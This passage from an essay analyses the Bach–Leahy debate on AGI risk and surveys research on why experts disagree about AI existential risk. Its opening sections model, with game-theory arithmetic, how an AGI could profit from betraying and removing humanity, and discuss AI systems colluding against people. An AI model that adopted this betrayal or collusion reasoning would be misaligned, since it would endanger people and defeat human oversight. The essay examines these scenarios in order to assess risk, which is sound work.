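This partly answers Trazzi. Mortal players can keep cooperating if they don't know which round will be the last and another round is likely enough. But Bach's "never" is too strong, because if each player expects the other to defect every time, both do best by defecting, however long the game lasts.

The bigger problem is that this result depends on the victim being able to retaliate. Suppose that the stronger player can betray the weaker one, remove it from the game, and earn 4 a round alone by using its resources. Cooperation would now require

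3/(1−d) ≥ 5 + 4d/(1−d), or equivalently d ≥ 2,

which is impossible. Patience makes things worse. The stronger player's total gain from betrayal is (2−d)/(1−d), which is 3 when d is 0.5, 11 when it is 0.9 and 101 when it is 0.99. A player that looks further ahead has more to gain from getting rid of its partner.

| Betrayer's payoff in each later round | Weight on the next round needed for cooperation |
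|---|---|
| 1 (permanent retaliation) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 or more | No weight is enough |

The length of the game does not protect people by itself, because an AGI playing for its own benefit would also need to gain more from having people as partners than from using their land and energy. Bach's comparison with cancer has the same weakness. A tumour dies with the patient, but an AGI that could run its own power stations and factories would not die with humanity. Bach mentioned an exception, an infectious cancer that spreads between Tasmanian devils and so can outlive its host.

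Bach's position is easier to defend if betrayal might fail. Suppose an attempt to remove the weaker player works with probability s and otherwise leads to permanent retaliation. The betrayer's expected payoff in each later round is then 1+3s, so a patient enough player will cooperate if s is below two-thirds. An AGI that was unsure of winning, or that feared punishment from a stronger agent, might therefore leave people alone. But people would be safe only while it remained unsure, and Leahy expected superintelligent systems to side with one another.

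### Love, insight and consciousness

Bach seems to know that self-interest is not enough. In a separate interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he said that if people and AI had only coercion and trade between them, the AI would quite likely decide that it did not need us and might put solar cells on the fields that feed us. This is essentially the case in which the stronger player earns 4 a round alone. Bach's solution was love, by which he meant discovering that others serve the same higher purpose. He again drew on Aquinas, who separated virtues such as prudence and justice from faith, hope and love. As Bach reads him, any rational agent, even a sociopathic one, can adopt the first group. Agents need the second group to join together into something larger, because they have to invest in it before it can give them anything back. On this reading, an AGI could be perfectly rational and still lack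 the love Bach relies on.

He also hoped for moral insight, and thought that an agent could discover what ought to be done. Critics reply with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. An AGI might understand why people value cooperation, and how much both sides could gain from it, without caring. Shapira compared us to mice whose home people are moving into. The mice could not predict what the newcomers would do, but they could work out that they would end up with less territory. Lumpenspace rejects the thesis. He argues that more intelligent minds increasingly want more intelligence and will not settle for boring goals, because minds that want anything else will be outcompeted. Even so, he put the chance that no biological humans remain at about 30%.

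Bach does not think that intelligence alone will make an AI good. In *EP 334 Worldviews*, Rutt said that a Waymo self-driving car is highly intelligent but not conscious. Bach agreed that the car did not need consciousness like ours, but doubted that its intelligence was comparable to a brain's. His hopes therefore depend on what consciousness would add. Consciousness isn't sufficient for kindness, since Genghis Khan was conscious. Bach's favourite model for a first conscious AI is the cat, but he told Trazzi that cats have a strong incentive to cooperate with people because otherwise they would have to find their own food. An AGI that could meet its own needs would not have that incentive. To support his view, Bach would need to show that a conscious system can come to share purposes with people and will continue to share them once it no longer needs us.

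### Bach's later work on machine consciousness

Bach has since founded the California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC) to study how machines might become conscious. CIMC's *Foundational White Paper* treats consciousness as a pattern of functions that researchers can build and test. The pattern includes second-order perception, or perceiving that one perceives, and a drive to maximise coherence. The paper also discusses the ethics of creating systems that may be conscious. According to *Joscha Bach presents “Machine Consciousness and Beyond”*, Lifeboat's summary of a 2025 talk, Bach thinks current language models only simulate experience, using what they have learned from human writing.

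This programme may show how to recognise a conscious machine, but it does not yet fill the gap in Bach's argument about values. Coherence could even increase the danger. Leahy feared superintelligent systems partly because they would be coherent enough to act together against people.

Bach returned to the idea of the longest game in a later podcast interview, The Trajectory's *Joscha Bach*, subtitled "Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games". Lifeboat's *Joscha Bach & Anders Sandberg* (2026), a conversation with a fellow researcher on the future of minds, covers, among other topics, whether moral coordination has a global optimum and whether that optimum is God. Bach told Rutt that the best agency people can create together is what we call God, and is ultimately our source of meaning.

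His emphasis has shifted a little. In 2023 he suggested to Trazzi that the purpose of agency might always be to minimise free energy, which roughly means making the world less surprising by predicting and controlling it better. He later told Rutt that this was not the best description of what people do, although it might hold for life or agency as a whole. He put more weight on social life, saying that people form families, companies and nations, and that these groups have to justify their purposes to one another if they want more than a truce.

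Rutt, who is chairman emeritus of CIMC and regards Bach as a colleague, asked whether this gave values any fundamental grounding. Bach answered that a higher purpose has to show in everyday conduct, because people can easily imagine that they are serving some global good. He was wary of politicians who cannot maintain a good relationship with their own children. He would first ask anyone claiming a higher purpose, "Do you harm people?" This is close to Leahy's test, and an AGI that killed Leahy's mother for the sake of a longer game would fail it. Bach has still not explained why an AGI would hold itself to that standard.

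## How the debate was received and what it shows about debating AI risk

Hardly anyone seems to have written about the debate. Trazzi's interview is the only substantial response, and there are no known forum posts or reviews devoted to the debate. So there is no body of informed opinion about what the main disagreement was or who argued better.

A dozen comments beneath MLST's improved recording give some idea of how the speakers came across, though people who comment on videos are not a typical audience. One viewer praised Bach for speaking with empathy and respect, and said people stop listening to speakers who do the opposite. Another found Leahy "annoying and standoffish" and thought he should have explained his position in detail instead of brushing questions aside. A third, more sympathetic to Leahy, took his point to be that nobody should assume AI will share our values. One viewer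 agreed with each man at different points, and another wanted the show to present such conversations as discussions rather than debates. Only three commenters addressed a particular argument, and no commenter said the debate had changed their mind about AI risk.

### The show's summary

The summary that MLST published with the recording makes the debate sound milder than it was. Leahy said that humanity "ends in ruin" by default, which the summary calls "an undesirable scenario". The summary also softens Bach's view of regulation, mentioning only his belief that it may address some concerns but can't stop progress. According to a question that Trazzi read out on The Inside View, Bach had said in the debate that European rules would wreck 80% of AI research. Bach did not dispute this, and replied that a lot of AI regulation could be beneficial but that he didn't see how anyone could enact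 it at the time.

Most of the summary reports the disagreement fairly, including Bach's belief that global control is unrealistic. But the last paragraph lists improved "coordination and control" among the things that could make a good outcome more likely, as if both men had recommended it, although it was one of their main disagreements.

### Did either man say what would change his mind?

Two speakers can identify the cruxes of their disagreement without either conceding anything, though it helps if each can say what evidence would prove him wrong. Neither MLST's summary nor the 15 quotations posted beneath the recording include any such evidence, but they cover only a small part of the 91-minute conversation, so one of the speakers may have mentioned some in passing.

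Leahy came closest to saying what would change his mind. He said that if people really have no control over where things are heading, humanity is finished. His campaigning therefore depends on people having some control, and he would have little reason to continue if someone proved they had none. But he did not say what would persuade him of that.

Bach would not have wanted a delay even if governments could enforce one, so an argument about coordination probably would not have changed his conclusion, though it could have changed Leahy's.

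In an interview of more than three hours on The Inside View, Trazzi asked Bach whether any event, such as a success in coordination, would make him doubt that humanity is doomed by default. Bach said that he could be wrong in many ways, then moved on to ageing, genome editing and settling Mars. Trazzi asked whether Bach would be willing to delay AI if, by 2030, a thousand people had been living on Mars for a year and parents could edit their children's genes. Bach asked in return whether the AI might have better opinions about this than people. Trazzi objected that by the time an AI could give better opinions than Bach, there would be little time left to act on them. Trazzi was right, because Bach's answer would put off the decision about whether to build AGI until something close to AGI already existed.

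Trazzi also tried to test Bach's values by asking whether he would let his wife and children die if a thousand new AGIs would come into being and experience the world more fully than they had. Bach responded with his analogy between AGI and photosynthesis and never said yes or no. It was a good question, because a "no" would have brought him closer to Leahy, and a "yes" would have made the difference in their values unmistakable. Bach later said he could imagine artificial minds he would die for, if they were interesting enough, but he was speaking only of his own life.

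Bach did state his position more clearly in the interview. Trazzi had once charted people's views on AI by whether they thought AGI would turn out well and how soon they expected it, and had put Bach next to Yudkowsky. Bach told him that this was wrong and called himself a "longtermist doomer who thinks AGI is good". (A longtermist gives great weight to the distant future.) He expected beings smarter and more conscious than people to take over many of the decisions people now make. He accepted that some would call this doom, but he thought the decisions would be better. This disagreement with Leahy is much sharper than any in MLST's summary.

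At the end, Trazzi asked Bach whether he had updated at all during the conversation. Bach did not answer, and advised frightened listeners to take a break and not to believe their own thoughts too literally. He said that reason can only make "decision trees", which are brittle because nobody can see all the options, and that intuition is in closer touch with reality. This may explain why he never named a crux. Looking for cruxes assumes that someone's view depends on a few claims they can state, and Bach seems to distrust such views. But people get their intuitions from experience, and nobody has experience of AGI.

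### Other debates

The Munk Debate in Toronto was more formal. According to the forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, each of the four speakers had six minutes for an opening statement, followed by short rebuttals, about 40 minutes of open discussion and closing summaries. In a vote before the debate, about two-thirds of the audience agreed that AI research poses an existential threat. Slightly fewer agreed in a second vote afterward, so LeCun and Mitchell won under the usual rule that the side that gains votes wins. A small shift in one audience is not much evidence about who was right, or even about which arguments persuade people.

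A vote also can't show whether the speakers addressed the same question. LeCun and Mitchell's side argued partly that worry about extinction distracts from the harms AI is already causing. That is a reason to ignore the risk only if the risk is tiny, which was the question under debate.

Commenters on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* argued about heuristics, or rules of thumb based on past experience. One wanted people to avoid them because they are easy to understand and therefore persuasive even when they mislead. Another replied that nobody can discuss something so speculative without them. Tegmark had used one when he said that human weapons had gone from killing dozens of people to killing millions. Bach and Leahy relied on precedents just as much, and would have needed to argue about which ones resemble AGI and why.

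In early 2024 Leahy debated Beff Jezos, the founder of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible. Mowshowitz's *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* (2024) called Leahy a "highly Worthy Opponent". A commenter doubted that Leahy's "current persona" would help the cause of AI safety, and thought that anyone serious about saving the world should work on their personality, because people are social primates. Viewers had made a similar complaint about Leahy's manner after the debate with Bach. The complaint matters to someone trying to build support for a policy, though it has no bearing on whether Leahy was right.

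A narrower conversation went better in June 2024, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the AI researcher François Chollet, who doubted that making language models larger would lead to AGI. The forum post *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling* praised them for discussing a key disagreement productively and in good faith. They could also test their disagreement using ARC, a set of visual puzzles Chollet had designed, on which language models did badly. That December, OpenAI's o3 model did far better on ARC than earlier models, and Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough, though he denied that o3 was AGI. Bach and Leahy had no such test, and rapid progress in AI could not have settled their argument because both expected it.

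### Research on why people disagree

Researchers have also tried to find cruxes more systematically. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together to find out why. It took place in April and May 2023, just before Bach and Leahy met, and followed a forecasting tournament in which experts and generalist forecasters had reached very different conclusions about AI.

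The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events), put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates as much as possible. Neither group moved much towards the other. They expected the answer to one of their best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one.

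A little arithmetic shows how a question can matter to both sides and still not bring them together. Let p be a person's estimate of the risk and c the chance they give to some future event. They would raise their estimate to p₁ if the event happened and lower it to p₀ if it did not. To be consistent, they need

p = c·p₁ + (1−c)·p₀.

Suppose a worried person puts the risk from AI at 20% and gives the event an even chance. They would raise their estimate to 30% if it happened and lower it to 10% if it did not. A sceptic puts the risk at 1%, gives the event a 10% chance, and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. If the event happens, the sceptic's estimate rises more than fivefold, but the gap between their estimates grows from 19 percentage points to 24.5. If it does not happen, the gap shrinks to 9.5. Nobody could do this exercise with Bach, because he would not give a starting estimate for any particular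 period.

The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute project agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Bach was closer to the sceptics, because he was certain of eventual doom but doubted that an AGI would be hostile.

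Academics who work with their opponents rarely abandon their theories either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. By that standard, a debate can succeed without converting either speaker, but only if they learn more exactly where they disagree.

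Observers can sometimes work out why debaters disagree. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025, revised September 2026) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, including Bach, had said about AI risk in episodes released up to March 2026. The researchers used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and then compare optimists with pessimists, including people who had never spoken to each other. They had 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions on existential risk. In 82% of the pairs they compared, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions.

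They then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled all the others. The table compares each type's share of these with the share it would have if people disagreed about every kind of premise equally often. The last column, which is not from the study, matches each type with a disagreement between Bach and Leahy.

| Type of disagreement | Share of root disagreements | Expected share | Example from Bach and Leahy |
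|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% | Would a delay make AGI safer? |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% | Will AGI turn against people? |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% | Did treaties restrain the nuclear powers? |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% | Can AI descendants make up for the loss of humanity? |

Disagreements about definitions account for the rest. The results fit Bach and Leahy's argument about steering AGI quite well, since the two men mostly disagreed about what would happen and why. The results fit their argument about alignment less well. Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and found that both considered extinction unacceptable but disagreed about how AI would develop and whether people could recover from its failures. Bach and Leahy disagreed about those questions too, but they also disagreed about what would count as a loss.

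In this respect, Bach and Leahy were closer to the guests who disagreed about AI companions, where the study found that values and definitions played a larger part. Those guests argued about whether a relationship with a machine could be genuine. When Bach calls AIs our "mind children", he raises a similar question, which no experiment will answer, about what counts as a descendant.

The study's obvious weakness is that language models did nearly all the analysis. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, but this check did not cover how the models had classified the disagreements. Speakers also often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5% of the premises about values and might have missed others. Leahy is an exception because he began his case by stating what he valued.

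*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offered another explanation. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, two-thirds of them academic researchers, and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool that its users could always switch off, and tended to want AGI soon. Those in the other expected advanced AI to be an agent with drives of its own, and were more cautious. Only 21% of all respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the term for Leahy's point that some things, such as energy, help with almost any goal. Those who knew less about it were more likely to say that people overstate the risks.

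Field suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. This may be true, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. About 90% of the people he emailed did not respond, so those who did may not be typical.

Field's explanation does not work for Bach, who knew the arguments and told Trazzi that writers such as Stanisław Lem had made most of them by the 1970s. He expected AI to become a conscious agent that people could not contain for ever, which should put him in the cautious cluster, but he wanted it to arrive sooner. Reading more about instrumental convergence would probably not have persuaded him to agree with Leahy.

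Field also had each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. None changed people's views much.

### Is public debate worthwhile?

A live event can have a larger effect, at least on newcomers. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 completed surveys both before and after.

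Their median estimate of the risk, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The change was smaller than this suggests, because people chose from broad ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose by only about six points, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

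The results support public debate in one way, because they show that people will reconsider a question this large after an hour. They are also a little worrying, because the people who knew least gained the most confidence after hearing mainly one advocate. Kestin and Soares did not test whether the changes lasted, and they acknowledged that people may have felt some pressure to report higher estimates after such a talk. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. An audience that heard Bach argue his case for an hour might have moved just as far the other way.

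Putting Bach and Leahy on stage together at least let listeners hear that Bach could expect AGI soon and still welcome it, and that Leahy could fear it despite having built language models. Listeners could also hear which questions each man avoided. Written exchanges give people more time to check each other's claims, but fewer people read them.

Bach told Trazzi that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Emily Bender, a linguist critical of claims about AI, had no reason to debate each other because both were ultimately doing politics. He also said that making people worry is a way to control them. Trazzi replied on The Inside View that optimists can do the same thing by promising only benefits and lobbying against regulation, and that they had far more money behind them. If both sides are trying to influence the public anyway, it is better for them to do it in debates, where someone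 can respond.

The greater danger is that debates turn a disagreement about evidence into a contest between camps. Koçak and colleagues warned that disagreements about forecasts and causes could become conflicts of identity that new evidence would do little to resolve. A host could make this less likely by asking each speaker beforehand to make a prediction that the other would reject and to say what result would make them reconsider their own position. Trazzi's experience suggests that some speakers would refuse, but the audience would then know who had refused.
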